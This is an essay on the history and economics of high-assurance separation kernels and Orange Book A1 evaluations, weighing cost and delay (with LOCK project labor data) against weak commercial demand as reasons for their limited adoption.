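# Why high-assurance separation products stayed confined to defense and avionics

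## What high-assurance separation products are and how they are certified

High-assurance separation products are operating systems, kernels and network devices that keep data of different sensitivity apart on shared hardware and come with unusually strong evidence that the separation holds against a skilled attacker. Most operating systems have passwords, file permissions and some isolation between programs, but few come with a mathematical proof about their design or a report from government analysts who tried to break in. Security engineers call this evidence assurance and distinguish it from security features, because a product can have every feature on a list and enforce none of them reliably.

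Starting in the early 1980s, the US government wrote standards for high-assurance separation products, evaluated them and bought some. Their vendors ranged from Honeywell to Green Hills Software, which makes operating systems for embedded computers. Military and intelligence users adopted a few of the products and aircraft makers adopted a few more, but hardly anyone else did. There are three competing explanations: the evidence needed for certification cost too much and took too long to produce, too few customers wanted the products, or too little software ran on them. To judge between these explanations, readers need to know what the products do and what their certificates cover, both of which go back to a problem the US Air Force had around 1970.

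### A monitor that checks every access

Time-sharing, which let many people work on one computer at once, reached the armed forces in the 1960s. The Air Force wanted to put users with different clearances on the same machine, but anyone who could write programs for such a machine could usually take control of its operating system and read whatever it held. A panel commissioned by Major Roger Schell of the Air Force estimated that running separate machines instead wasted about $100 million a year, according to MacKenzie and Pottinger's *Mathematics, Technology, and Trust* (1997).

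The panel's report, Anderson's *Computer Security Technology Planning Study* (1972), noted that every known "tiger team", a group assigned to break into a system to expose its weaknesses, had succeeded. Even if a team had failed, no one would have known whether the system was secure, because the team could have missed holes. So the panel asked what a system must look like before anyone could show that it has no holes.

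Its answer was the reference monitor. Whenever a program tries to use data, a device or another program, this mechanism checks the attempt against a list of what the user running the program may do. Anderson attached three conditions. The check must always run, and the mechanism must be impossible to tamper with. It must also be small enough for people to analyze and test all of it, since otherwise nobody knows whether it works in every case.

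These conditions are hard to meet. In GCOS III, the operating system of a Honeywell mainframe of the time, the hardware acted as a kind of monitor by confining each user's program to its own stretch of memory. But to read a file or print, a program called on the supervisor, most of which ran with that confinement switched off, so the check did not always run. Treating the supervisor itself as the monitor would not have solved the problem, because with its supporting software it came to between 200,000 and 300,000 instructions, far too many to analyze completely. It was also vulnerable to tampering, since testers had already broken into it more than once.

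The security kernel, Schell's idea, is the software part of a reference monitor. It sits directly on the hardware, beneath the rest of the operating system, and meets the three conditions with help from the processor. Only code running in the processor's privileged mode can change the tables that determine which memory and devices a program can reach. If the kernel alone runs in that mode, other programs can reach only what the kernel has allowed, so the check always runs. The kernel leaves its own memory out of the tables for other programs, which protects it from tampering. Its designers keep it small by moving everything they can outside it. An early demonstration kernel by the MITRE Corporation, a nonprofit research contractor, had about 20 subroutines and 1,000 instructions, according to MacKenzie and Pottinger. Later kernels were much larger.

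### Rules for secrets, and the programs that must break them

The Air Force wanted its kernels to enforce multilevel security, in which one system holds data of several classifications for users with different clearances. Ordinary file permissions can't do this, because a file's owner, or any program the owner runs, can change them. Multilevel security needs mandatory access control, a set of rules in the system's policy that no user or program can alter. In the 1970s, David Bell and Leonard LaPadula at MITRE wrote the standard mathematical version, which centers on two rules about labels.

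Suppose a captain with a secret clearance runs a text formatter in which a foreign agent has hidden extra code (a Trojan horse). The formatter runs with the captain's clearance. If the hidden code tries to open a top-secret file, the kernel compares the labels and blocks it under the "no read up" rule. The code can open a secret deployment plan, as the captain can, but if it tries to copy the plan into an unclassified file, where an accomplice without a clearance could read it, the kernel blocks the copy under the "no write down" rule. Paper documents needed only the first rule, because the services trusted officers with clearances not to copy secrets into open memos. Not every program can be trusted that way, so the kernel also enforces the second rule, which it does by comparing labels, without determining whether the program is hostile.

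Information can also leak through things that carry no label. Most systems block changes to a file while another program is reading it. A hostile program with top-secret access can therefore leak secrets by reading an unclassified file in a pattern. An uncleared accomplice who keeps trying to write to that file learns the pattern, one bit at a time, from which attempts fail. Engineers call this kind of leak a covert channel. Engineers on the 1970s projects could narrow these channels but found no practical way to remove them all, and closing them often slowed the machine for legitimate users.

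*Design and Verification of Secure Systems* (Rushby, 1981) uses the example of a print spooler, the program that queues jobs for the printer. The spooler must read files of every classification, so it runs at the highest level. The queued files keep their owners' labels so that users can check on their own jobs. The spooler should delete each file after printing it, but deleting counts as writing, and a top-secret program may not write to an unclassified file. So the designers exempt the spooler from the rule, then the backup program, and then parts of the network software.

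Security engineers call the exempt programs "trusted", which means only that the system's security depends on them. The kernel, the trusted programs and the hardware make up the trusted computing base (TCB), which is everything that must work correctly for the policy to hold. An evaluator has to examine all of it, even if the kernel is small and simple.

### Rushby's separation kernel

John Rushby, working at the University of Newcastle upon Tyne, thought the exemptions pointed to a mistake in the basic idea. A kernel that imposes one policy on a whole system will be wrong for some of its parts, because what makes a component such as a print spooler safe depends heavily on what that component does. His best example is the ACCAT Guard, which passed messages between a highly classified system and a less classified one. Messages going up passed freely, while a human officer reviewed every message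 coming down. Its builders put it on KSOS, a kernel whose policy let information flow only upward. Passing messages down violated the kernel's policy, so trusted programs had to do that half of the Guard's work, and verifying them took far more effort than planned.

Rushby's alternative starts from separate machines, with each user's private computer connected by dedicated lines to a file server and a print server. Nobody needs to verify the private computers, since no line runs directly between them that could carry secrets. Only the servers need checking, each against rules that suit its job.

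Buying a computer for every component gets expensive, so Rushby put the components back onto one processor. They run on what he named a separation kernel, whose only task is to give each component an environment indistinguishable from a machine of its own, with a few known communication lines to the others. The kernel holds no classification labels and no rules about reading up or writing down. The few components that do a security job contain all of the policy. Engineers now use the term "partition" for each isolated share of the machine, which has its own memory, processor time and devices.

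Such a kernel can be tiny. One already running on a PDP-11/34 minicomputer at the Royal Signals and Radar Establishment in Malvern, England, took up about 5,000 words of memory, including its data. Its designers kept it small by giving each partition a fixed area of memory and a fixed set of devices. Each partition ran until it voluntarily gave up the processor, so the kernel needed no scheduler. The designers also banned direct memory access, which lets a disk or network card write to memory without going through the processor, because it bypasses the processor's memory protection. Few designers could accept that ban on a modern machine, so most rely on extra hardware that limits which memory each device can reach.

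Rushby also proposed an indirect way to verify that a separation kernel provides the planned channels and no others, which is awkward to prove directly. The verifier cuts the planned channels in the analysis and proves that the partitions are then isolated. For example, if partition A writes to a shared object X and partition B reads it, the verifier replaces X with X1 for A and X2 for B. If A and B are then completely isolated, X was the only channel between them.

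Isolation has a short definition. Take two partitions, RED and BLACK. Let RED(s) be the state of RED's imaginary private machine when the real machine is in state s, and BLACK(s) the same for BLACK. When the real machine executes an operation for RED and moves from state s to state t, two equations must hold:

- RED(t) = op(RED(s)), where op is an operation of RED's private machine
- BLACK(t) = BLACK(s)

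RED gets the same result it would get if it were alone, and nothing changes for BLACK. Four more conditions cover input and output devices and the choice of the next operation. The equations leave out time, so information about one partition may still leak to a neighbor that can measure how long it waited for the processor.

### MILS with three partitions

In *A Trusted Computing Base for Embedded Systems*, Rushby (1984) complained that security kernels had become large, complex and unstructured, and proposed building up in layers from a bare isolation mechanism. A design style called MILS (multiple independent levels of security) grew out of this work. Engineers compose a system from small parts, evaluate the parts separately, and run them on a separation kernel.

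Suppose a military planning office has to send supply orders from its secret network to contractors on an unclassified one. A MILS device could do this with three partitions. One holds the network card and networking software for the secret side, and another holds the same for the unclassified side. The third holds a guard, a program that checks data before it passes from one security domain to another. The guard has no network card. The kernel's configuration allows data to flow from the secret partition to the guard and from the guard to the unclassified partition. It lists no direct flow between the two network partitions, so they share no memory through which data could pass.

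When an order arrives from the secret network, the secret partition places it in memory it shares with the guard. The guard checks that the message has the fixed form of a supply order, that every field holds a permitted value, and that an authorized officer has signed it. The guard copies the order into the memory it shares with the unclassified side only after all three checks pass.

An attacker on the unclassified network who completely takes over that partition gets only the orders that have already left. A Trojan horse in the secret partition can leak somewhat more by disguising secrets as plausible supply orders, though only a little at a time. Rushby accepted the same remaining risk in his example of an encryption device, where a simple filter limited what could bypass the cipher.

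For the rule that secrets leave only through the guard, the TCB consists of the hardware, the kernel with its configuration, and the guard. It excludes the two bodies of networking software, which are by far the largest programs in the device. If the office later wants different release rules, it replaces the guard and keeps the evidence for the kernel. The commercial promise of MILS was that one very expensive evaluation could be reused in many products.

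Rushby expected sceptics to object that the components interact, so nobody can study them separately. He answered that a conventional system contains the same interactions but hides them. That is a fair answer, but somebody still has to analyze the interactions for every new device.

### The Orange Book and what A1 proved

Buyers needed a way to compare such claims. In 1981 the Department of Defense set up a Computer Security Center within the National Security Agency (NSA) to evaluate commercial products. Schafer recalls in *If A1 is the Answer What was the Question* that drafts of the Center's criteria came out in powder blue, white and olive green. The final version, *Trusted Computer System Evaluation Criteria*, came out in orange on 15 August 1983 and is commonly called the Orange Book. It ranks systems in seven classes, each of which includes the requirements of the classes below it.

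| Class | Name | Main addition |
|---|---|---|
| D | Minimal Protection | Little or nothing |
| C1 | Discretionary Security Protection | Users control who may open their files |
| C2 | Controlled Access Protection | Audit records for each user; no remains of old data in new files |
| B1 | Labeled Security Protection | Labels and mandatory access control |
| B2 | Structured Protection | A formal model of the policy; a search for covert channels |
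| B3 | Security Domains | A TCB small enough to analyze, with a convincing argument that its specification fits the model |
| A1 | Verified Design | Formal proof about the design |

A1 added almost no features to B3 but required more evidence, which the Department of Defense (1985) set out in the book's second edition. The developer had to write a mathematical model of the security policy, then a formal top-level specification that described precisely what each call into the TCB did, including its error messages. The developer then had to show, with a proof tool endorsed by the Center, that the specification conformed to the model, and had to use formal methods to search for covert channels. Testing could turn up a few correctable flaws in the code but no design flaws, and customers had to be able to check that their copy matched the master.

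However, the proof went only as far as the specification. The developer then had to map the specification to the source code, but could do so by hand if necessary. The drafts had included a further class, A2, with verification down to the source code. *The Birth and Death of the Orange Book* (Lipner, 2015) describes how this class shrank to a speculative passage headed "Beyond Class A1".

Robert Boyer and J Strother Moore, who built one of the best-known theorem provers, called proving a design without proving its code a "travesty of mathematical proof". They were right that the code matters, because attackers exploit running code. Peter Neumann of the research institute SRI defended proving only the design. He argued that proving the code is useless if the specification is wrong, and that by the time anyone has proved a whole system, the vendor is selling a later version.

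The first product to reach A1 was Honeywell's Secure Communications Processor (SCOMP), a minicomputer with its own security kernel. According to the Center's report, *Secure Communications Processor (SCOMP). STOP Release 2.1* (Padilla and Benzel, 1985), Honeywell requested the evaluation in the summer of 1982. That was a year before the criteria were final. The rating came in 1984, according to Lipner's tally of evaluations, though the report is dated 1985. Padilla and Benzel state that the developers had corrected every flaw the testers found, but that this did not guarantee there were no others.

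### Common Criteria, protection profiles and the SKPP

European governments had meanwhile written their own criteria, so vendors had to pass two evaluations. The Common Criteria, an international standard that Lipner dates to a 1999 agreement, replaced both sets.

Each Orange Book class specified both security features and the evidence for them, so no product could reach A1 without labels. The Common Criteria specify the two separately. A protection profile is a published set of security requirements for one kind of product, such as firewalls or smart cards. An evaluation assurance level (EAL) specifies how deeply the product is examined. At EAL1 the evaluators do little more than test the product's functions. EAL4 includes a methodical review of the design and is about the highest level a vendor can reach with ordinary commercial engineering. From EAL5 up, the developer describes the design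 in semiformal notation, and EAL7 requires formal verification of it.

A buyer can therefore learn very little from a high EAL alone. Windows 2000 earned EAL4 against a profile that assumed users were not hostile, and the evaluators checked fairly rigorously whether it met that modest claim.

The NSA's Separation Kernel Protection Profile (SKPP) of 2007 required a product to isolate partitions and permit only the flows in its configuration, with control down to individual programs and resources inside a partition. The product had to maintain that separation during startup and recovery from failures. The evaluation included the hardware, so a certificate covered a kernel on a particular machine. The SKPP required evidence at roughly EAL6, with some requirements from EAL7. This included formal specification and proof for the upper layers of the design, less formal arguments from there down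 to the code, an analysis of covert channels, protected delivery to the customer, and penetration testing by the NSA. Green Hills Software's INTEGRITY-178B received the first certificate in 2008, for a version on one named circuit board with a PowerPC processor.

Aviation authorities certify software for safety under guidance called DO-178, which sets levels by how much harm a failure could do. The ARINC 653 standard describes how an operating system gives each program fixed memory and time slots so that a faulty program cannot disturb the others. Both mainly address accidents, whereas a security evaluator assumes that a skilled attacker wrote one of the programs to leak data, so the evaluator looks for covert channels and deliberate back doors.

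| Year | Event |
|---|---|
| 1972 | The Anderson report defines the reference monitor |
| 1981 | Rushby proposes the separation kernel |
| 1983 | The Department of Defense publishes the Orange Book |
| 1984 | SCOMP earns the first A1 rating |
| 1999 | The Common Criteria replace the Orange Book |
| 2007 | The NSA publishes the SKPP |
| 2008 | INTEGRITY-178B receives the first SKPP certificate |
| 2011 | The NSA withdraws the SKPP |

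## The case that assurance cost too much and took too long

The simplest explanation for the poor sales is that the evidence required for a rating such as A1 cost more than a commercial product could earn back, and that the product was out of date by the time the evidence was complete.

Cost and delay reinforce each other. By the time a vendor finishes a long evaluation, its product is old and expensive, so buyers with a choice take something newer and cheaper with less assurance. The vendor then has to recover the same costs from fewer customers, which raises the price again. MacKenzie and Pottinger call this a vicious circle, and report a widespread view by the early 1990s that the market for secure computers had not worked well.

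Many people who built these systems say that assurance cost too much and took too long. Checking that claim requires figures for how much the assurance evidence added to a product's cost and how long it delayed the product. One US program kept unusually good records.

### The labor records of LOCK

LOCK (Logical Coprocessing Kernel) was a government program to build a system that met or exceeded A1. Honeywell won the contract in 1987 and spun the team off in 1989 as Secure Computing Corporation. Development ran until 1992 and cost about $23 million. Federal contracting rules required staff to book their hours to one of more than 300 tasks, and government auditors checked the records. Smith, who had joined the project in the early 1990s, sorted those hours into categories in *Cost Profile of a Highly Assured, Secure Operating System* (2001).

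LOCK's TCB contained 115,887 lines of code, excluding comments and blank lines, almost all of it in C. Fewer than 1,000 of those lines ran in the processor's privileged mode. The rest included the storage manager, the device drivers and the software for a coprocessor that made every access decision. Users worked in LOCK/ix, a version of Unix that ran outside the TCB and therefore needed no special assurance. LOCK also had a built-in encryption unit, which had to satisfy a different set of government rules.

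| Activity | Hours | Share |
|---|---|---|
| System engineering | 28,848 | 14% |
| TCB software | 64,448 | 30% |
| Formal assurance of the TCB | 37,581 | 18% |
| LOCK/ix | 18,250 | 9% |
| Encryption software | 19,490 | 9% |
| Assurance of the encryption | 6,582 | 3% |
| Integration and testing | 36,192 | 17% |
| Total | 211,391 | 100% |

Assurance added 37,581 hours to the 64,448 hours of other work on the security-critical software, an increase of 58%. For the whole program, Smith combines the two kinds of assurance, which added 44,163 hours to 167,228 hours of other work, or 26%. That figure includes the encryption approval, which had nothing to do with A1. If only the formal work for A1 is counted as extra, and everything else as ordinary program work, the increase is about 22%.

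The same records give the time per line of code:

- TCB code without the formal work took 64,448 / 115,887 = 0.56 hours per line, or 33 minutes.
- TCB code with the formal work took 102,029 / 115,887 = 0.88 hours per line, or 53 minutes.
- New kernel code for LOCK/ix took about 15 minutes per line, if the lead developer was right that it absorbed 85% of the LOCK/ix hours.

The TCB programmers needed more than twice as long per line as their LOCK/ix colleagues, even before any proof work. Part of the gap arose because LOCK/ix started from an existing portable Unix kernel. But part of it probably comes from writing code to match a rigorous specification, and the 58% figure excludes that extra effort. Smith warns that his figures omit any costs or savings that high assurance caused in the ordinary engineering.

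The 58% is uncertain in other ways too. Some of the system engineering and testing hours also belonged to the TCB, and adding them to the baseline would lower the figure. But the figure also leaves out work, because LOCK never completed an A1 evaluation. The team spent 9,217 hours matching the specification to the code, yet finished this only for the data structures and two of the TCB's services. A company aiming for the rating would have had to do the rest, then pay for any revisions the evaluators demanded. Secure Computing was new and short of money, and decided it could not take that risk. Smith (2013), in *TCSEC*, a set of conference notes, recalls that the team had expected the NSA to pay for the evaluation, since LOCK was the agency's project, but that the NSA wasn't prepared to when the time came.

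The records show 245,041 hours, including management and hardware. If the $23 million was spent in proportion to hours, the formal assurance cost roughly $3.5 million. A commercial vendor would have had to pay for the rest of the system as well. *Product Evaluations* (Smith 1999), a post to a cryptography mailing list, quotes an estimate that Peter Gutmann of the University of Auckland had obtained for a commercial A1 product. The estimate was three to five years of work, a staff growing from 10 to 30 people, and perhaps $15 to $20 million. Gutmann added that there was no rule of thumb for the higher levels because vendors attempted them so rarely.

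### What the formal work found

A vendor might still accept a 58% higher cost for its critical software if the product became visibly better. Smith counted the flaws the LOCK team found in the multilevel security mechanisms and noted which activity exposed each one.

| Activity | Share of flaws found | Share of effort |
|---|---|---|
| System specifications | 21% | 19% |
| Formal design specifications | 25% | 27% |
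| Matching specifications to code | 18% | 12% |
| Proofs | 25% | 8% |
| Integration and testing | 11% | 34% |

The formal specifications, the matching and the proofs together found 68% of the flaws and took 47% of the effort. The proofs alone found a quarter of the flaws with 8% of the effort, but that 8% excludes the work of writing the specifications, which the proofs require.

However, these numbers overstate the value of the formal work compared with testing. LOCK began as a research project, and when money was tight its managers put formal assurance ahead of testing. They never systematically tested every access that a set of security levels should allow or forbid. The team on the follow-on project did, and found numerous flaws in the multilevel mechanisms. If LOCK's team had done the same, testing would have found a larger share of LOCK's flaws.

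The follow-on project was the Standard Mail Guard, which passes email between secret and unclassified military networks. Turning LOCK into the guard cost another $9 million over two years. During one 90-day period, the project's staff found about 205 flaws, including 39 (19%) found by the formal assurance team. That team put in a third to a half as much effort as the testers but found fewer flaws for its effort, because only 24 of the 205 flaws, or 12%, involved multilevel security (the abstract of Smith's paper gives 14%). The others affected qualities such as stability and performance, which the Orange Book did not require to be formally specified. The formal team found some of these only by accident.

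Customers care a great deal about those flaws. Smith reports that LOCK, even with its proofs, was too unreliable for serious use, while the guard went into service around the world after heavy testing. About half of the guard's development effort went into making LOCK stable and fast enough. One acceptance test ran for more than 500 hours.

The guard's software also had to bypass the multilevel policy to send messages to lower security levels, a problem Rushby had described years earlier in the ACCAT Guard. The proofs for the first release showed that the system enforced multilevel security except where privileged software bypassed it, so they did not cover the one job the customer had bought the machine to do. The developers later extended the formal policy to cover the guard's own rules, which made the proofs relevant again.

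This makes the cost argument stronger than the 58% does alone. Formal assurance was good at finding the flaws it was designed to find. In both projects, the formal specifications and proofs found about half of the multilevel security flaws, though nobody knows how many of them would have escaped testing. But a commercial vendor would have had to pay for both the formal work and a full testing program before the product was fit to sell.

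Roger Schell, who came up with the security kernel, rejected Smith's numbers. He told Smith in 2013 that they looked nothing like what he had seen on other A1 projects, especially Blacker, a set of devices for securing a military data network. He concluded that the LOCK team had not carried out the A1 process correctly. Smith replied that Schell had no documentation and that peer-reviewed papers on LOCK contradicted him. Smith has the stronger case because he published his hours and Schell did not. But LOCK is only one project, its staff were partly doing research, and another team might well have had a surcharge of 30% or 100%.

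### Proof with the tools of the 1980s

Much of the expense came from the tools. The Center's list of approved proof tools had only three entries. SCOMP, the first A1 system, had a kernel of about 10,000 lines and roughly as much trusted software outside it. A 1985 account that MacKenzie and Pottinger quote describes the verification effort as very large. The tools were often slow and hard to use, and could not completely process a complex specification, so analysts had to do many parts by hand.

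LOCK's mathematicians had similar trouble a few years later with Gypsy, a language and proof tool from the University of Texas. They wrote 33,895 lines of it, of which 61% were lemmas, intermediate results that the prover needed to check the proofs automatically. Human readers learned nothing new about the system from them. Checking was so slow that one mathematician ran three proofs at once on three expensive workstations. Some of the team doubted whether Gypsy's proof checking was sound, and the proofs were too long to recheck by hand. The team had more success with proofs in the style of mathematics journals, which skip the obvious steps and which other mathematicians can read. However, human readers may miss errors that a machine would catch.

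All of this concerned the design, and proving the code was far harder. One project that did so, the Encrypted Packet Interface, used Gypsy to verify a program of just over 4,000 lines. Highly trained specialists verified perhaps two to six lines per working day, and there were probably fewer than 200 such specialists in total.

At that rate, verifying the code of LOCK's TCB would have taken between 19,000 and 58,000 working days. All 200 specialists, working on nothing else, would have needed between five months and well over a year. The estimate is crude, since the difficulty of a proof is not proportional to the number of lines, but it shows why the Orange Book required only design proofs. The seL4 team proved a kernel's code in 2009, with much better tools.

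Even design proofs were hard to fit into a normal project. The System Development Corporation, a defense contractor, first gave formal specifications to programmers, who could not understand them. It then gave the specification work to a separate group of mathematicians. The programmers finished first, and their code no longer matched the written design, so the mathematicians ended up writing the specification from the code, too late to catch design mistakes before they were built. On Blacker, the company did better by training each group in the other's methods and having the formal team read the design documents and code. Its staff still wrote and proved each specification an average of about three times before they got the level of detail right.

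Government approval of the tools caused some of the expense. Stephen Walker, who had led the Pentagon's computer security initiative, complained that developers of approved tools had to convert them to run on Multics, the Center's mainframe system, while everyone else was moving to stand-alone machines. Approval also brought export controls. In Walker's view, this used up the energy of the few people who could have improved the tools.

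### The calendar of an evaluation

Once the evidence existed, a government team or a licensed laboratory had to examine it. Development of Blacker began in 1984, and it received its A1 rating seven years later, in 1991. Evaluation took five of those years, so it must have started while the developers were still at work. By the time of the rating, according to Peter Neumann, the vendor was three or four versions ahead of the evaluated product.

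The Common Criteria did not solve the problem of cost and delay. In the United States, the National Information Assurance Partnership (NIAP), run by the NSA and the national standards institute, oversees evaluations by commercial laboratories. Green Hills Software (2005) announced that NIAP had accepted its plan for INTEGRITY-178B, which later became the first kernel certified under the SKPP. The announcement and the certificate records together provide most of the product's timeline.

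| Date | Event |
|---|---|
| April 2005 | Green Hills picks a laboratory and the evaluation begins |
| 12 August 2005 | NIAP accepts the evaluation plan |
| 1 September 2008 | NIAP certifies the kernel on one circuit board with a PowerPC 750CXe processor |
| 31 July 2009 | NIAP extends the certificate to a processor card for the Joint Strike Fighter, with a PowerPC 7448 |
| 31 January 2011 | NIAP certifies version 4.2 on the original board and processor |
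| 20 July 2012 | The first certificate stops being valid |

The first evaluation took three years and five months, almost as long as the resulting certificate was valid. The certificate lasted three years and ten months, according to sec-certs' *Green Hills Software INTEGRITY-178B Separation Kernel*, a record in a database of security certificates. This was a favorable case, because Green Hills already held safety certifications for use in aircraft and the laboratory could draw on the evidence behind them.

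In the later entries, NIAP recorded the extension to the fighter's processor card as a maintenance update 11 months after the original certificate, which is fairly quick for a kernel at this level. But version 4.2 got a separate certificate with its own validation report. NIAP's *Common Criteria Certificate* (2011) names the same board and processor as in 2008. A customer who wanted the certified combination in 2011 still had to use the hardware that Green Hills had submitted for the first evaluation, which a maker of office servers could hardly have sold. The expiry in 2012 is weaker evidence of obsolescence, because the NSA had withdrawn the SKPP the year before.

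Yet in the same 2005 announcement, three years before INTEGRITY-178B was certified, Green Hills claimed that customers had already designed it into the Boeing 787, the Airbus A380 and several military aircraft. If so, the slow security evaluation did not delay those sales. A long wait would then hurt sales only to customers who require the certificate before buying.

### What ordinary evaluations cost

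Vendors complained about cost and delay even at much lower assurance levels, which required no formal proofs. In 2006 the Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal programs for Congress, reviewed NIAP and collected sample costs from vendors. According to Smith's account of the figures, an EAL4 evaluation cost $150,000 to $350,000 and took 9 to 25 months.

The cost was modest for a large software company. Even the top figure is about a tenth of the roughly $3.5 million for LOCK's formal work, though the two figures measure different things, since an A1 vendor had to create a new kind of evidence and find rare specialists to do it. Time was a bigger problem. Route Fifty's *GAO* (2006), a news article about the review, reports that auditors found agencies often could not find the products they needed on the certified list, or found only older versions. Daniel Kent, an engineering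 director at Cisco, said that products could be obsolete by the time they were approved, and that the process should ideally take no more than six months. The quickest EAL4 evaluation in GAO's range took nine months.

GAO also criticized NIAP for having no evidence that evaluation made products more secure. A vendor can pass the cost of evaluation on to customers more easily if it can tell them what they are getting for it.

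Smith's counts of evaluated products suggest that many vendors made the same calculation. He estimated that only about 3% to 6% of the security products reviewed in trade magazines in 2003 and 2004 had been evaluated, though the share was closer to 20% for firewalls. Many vendors had one product evaluated and then stopped. Others built up a permanent evaluation staff, included the expense in their prices, and kept going. The Orange Book's ranked classes were meant to encourage vendors to seek higher ratings, but Smith found that very few products moved to a higher level between 1984 and 2006.

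### Whether a 26% surcharge is prohibitive

A sceptic can accept all of LOCK's numbers and still reject the conclusion. LOCK's formal assurance took 37,581 hours, only slightly more than the 36,192 spent on integration and testing, and nobody claims that testing priced commercial software out of the market. Companies pay 26% more for things they want enough. LOCK's security also sacrificed little speed. With its coprocessor, it ran at about 97% of the speed of a comparable Unix machine in a standard benchmark.

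The best answer is that 26% is too low for most vendors, because it compares LOCK with a hypothetical LOCK that had the same new TCB but no proofs. A computer company in 1987 already had an operating system to sell. That system was usually far too big to analyze, so the company had to write a new one to offer an A1 product. Its extra cost was then close to the cost of the whole program, which was $23 million for LOCK, and it had two operating systems to maintain. Smith notes that vendors generally sold multilevel systems as separate products, with higher prices and lower performance than their standard systems. Some of the money went to encryption and a new version of Unix rather than assurance, but the extra cost to a vendor with an existing product was still much more than 26%.

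Delay also did more damage than the labor figures indicate. When the project started in 1987, LOCK's designers planned for many users sharing one machine through text terminals, the same setup the Orange Book was written for. By 1991 offices had moved to desktop PCs connected to network servers. LOCK had no windows or graphics, and the team added networking only in 1992. In Smith's words, it had become "a solution looking for a problem." Digital Equipment Corporation reached a similar point with its own A1 kernel and canceled it after most of a decade.

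It isn't clear that assurance caused LOCK's delay, though. The team wrote its proofs in parallel with the software because its managers feared that long delays would get the project canceled, and Smith reports no serious holdups from this. Any new operating system takes years to write, and LOCK would still have faced the same PCs in 1991 without the proofs. The formal evaluation at the end would have been the slowest part of assurance, but LOCK skipped it. Judging by Blacker and INTEGRITY-178B, it could have added several years.

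Vendors could also have to repeat the work, because an Orange Book rating applied to one release of the software on one hardware base, and even a minor revision could require a new evaluation. In the late 1980s the Center created a program that let vendors' own trained analysts review changes and keep a rating current. As of 1992, however, it covered only classes C1 to B1, which excluded vendors at B2 and above, who had the most evidence to redo.

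If a company with a system like LOCK released a new version every year and had to redo a fifth of the formal work each time, it would need about 7,500 hours a year, or four full-time specialists from a very small pool. After five new versions, the repeated work would have taken as many hours as the original, and the company would still have to wait for an evaluator before it could sell each version as certified. The fraction would depend on how much had changed, and a move to a new processor could require redoing more. When LOCK's hardware grew old, the software did not port easily to newer machines. The NSA, which had more money and more interest in LOCK than any bank or hospital, chose not to repeat the work with a more portable version.

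The Mail Guard's history suggests that buyers could do without the formal evaluation. Secure Computing gave customers its specifications and proofs directly, and military sites used them, along with independent testing, to approve the guard for classified data. Removing the official rating, with its cost and delay, got a product based on LOCK into service, but the customers were still military. Outside government, the company sold a firewall that reused part of LOCK's design.

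Whether $3.5 million of formal work is too expensive also depends on how many copies the vendor sells. The work adds $35 to the price of each machine if it is spread over 100,000 machines, but $35,000 if it is spread over 100, which few buyers outside a ministry of defense would pay.

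## The case that too few customers wanted it

Honeywell sold fewer than 30 of the original SCOMP and never broke even on it, according to C. Bonneau of Honeywell. If SCOMP's formal work had cost as much as LOCK's, it would have added more than $115,000 to the price of each machine. The cost argument therefore depends partly on why so few customers bought it.

Steven Lipner, who managed and then canceled Digital Equipment Corporation's A1 project, holds that neither companies nor government agencies valued what the Orange Book required vendors to build. But Roger Schell, who set up the Center as its deputy director, says the government led vendors to expect a market and then didn't provide one. Both men have a personal stake in the question, since Lipner ended a project that some of his own engineers thought would sell, and Schell left the government for Gemini Computers, a company he had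 co-founded to sell operating systems.

### A market that the planners assumed

The 1972 Anderson panel gave little thought to who besides the government might buy a secure computer. Lipner finds it surprising that the panel's report does not discuss the commercial computer industry, which treated government requirements as only one consideration among many. The panel assumed that once the research was finished, the government would request proposals and suppliers would deliver, much as they did with other military equipment.

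The Air Force didn't carry out its part of this plan. Some senior officials believed industry would solve any problem worth solving, and by 1976 the Air Force had canceled its main project, a security kernel for Honeywell's Multics time-sharing system. Schell remembers the Pentagon's research office objecting that such a kernel would not be useful even if it worked.

In the late 1970s Stephen Walker, by then at the Office of the Secretary of Defense, changed the strategy so that the Department would publish criteria and commercial vendors would build products to meet them. This moved much of the financial risk from the government to the vendors, who would accept it only if they expected sales. According to Schell, vendors took the founding of the Center as a sign that a market was coming. The Center intended contracts to specify a class, such as A1 for one job and B2 for another.

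The Center's staff expected vendors to start with C2 ratings for their existing products, add labels to reach B1, and then build new systems for B2 and above. The staff called B1 "mandatory access control training wheels". But vendors doubted the highest classes from the start. While the Center was drafting the criteria, they commented at length on the lower classes and contributed almost nothing on A1. Schell recalls that IBM's managers had sworn after the painful launch of System/360 never to introduce another new operating system, and that they dismissed any talk of a security kernel.

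The Center also belonged to the NSA, which had little use for the products because it did its own classified work on closed machines whose users were all cleared for everything on them. When the military services discussed where to put a computer security center, Schell says, they agreed only that it should not be at the NSA. They feared that an agency with no urgent need for multilevel systems would set a standard nobody could meet.

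### Companies had little use for labels

The Orange Book's higher classes were designed for organizations with clearances and classifications, which most companies don't have. Banks also worry more about unauthorized changes to data than about leaks. Suppose a clerk who can edit payment records changes an amount and sends the difference to a friend. The clerk reads and writes at a single level, so the rules "no read up" and "no write down" don't stop the fraud.

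Lipner did not oppose mandatory controls, and in 1982 he had published a paper on their use in commercial applications. But he writes that by 1990 it was evident that commercial customers did not require the controls and would not use them. He is nearly as pessimistic about government customers. The Pentagon's Air Force data center reportedly found the controls useful, but they proved almost unusable in a Navy experiment with multilevel email.

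At least one commercial system, Multics, was an exception. In the 1970s the Air Force and Honeywell split the cost of adding labels and mandatory controls to it evenly. Honeywell then shipped the same code to every customer and turned the controls on for those who bought the option. The new version ran slightly faster because the engineers had also cleaned up other code. Schell says that General Motors used the controls and that he understood Ford did too. This evidence is thin, but it suggests that some companies could use labels that came with a system they already wanted and cost little extra.

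Low sales of A1 systems are also weaker evidence of low demand for assurance than they seem. *Musings on a Book of Orange*, a retrospective on the criteria, points out that multilevel security needs high assurance, but a system can have high assurance without being multilevel. The Orange Book bundled the two, so a bank that wanted very strong evidence that a simple payment device was secure had no class to ask for. Still, most companies did not think they faced the same attackers as the military and were not much bothered by the modest assurance of the C classes.

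### Digital's VAX security kernel

Digital's project is the best test of commercial demand, because Digital was a large computer maker and designed the product to run software its customers already had. Digital conceived the project in 1981, and a feasibility study in 1982 was favorable. A research prototype was running by 1984.

The product was a virtual machine monitor, software that runs directly on the hardware and gives each operating system above it what looks like a complete computer. In *A VMM Security Kernel for the VAX Architecture*, Karger, Zurko and colleagues describe how they used hardware, microcode and software to aim for A1 while keeping the standard interfaces and applications of VMS and ULTRIX-32. VMS was Digital's main operating system for its VAX computers, and ULTRIX was its version of Unix.

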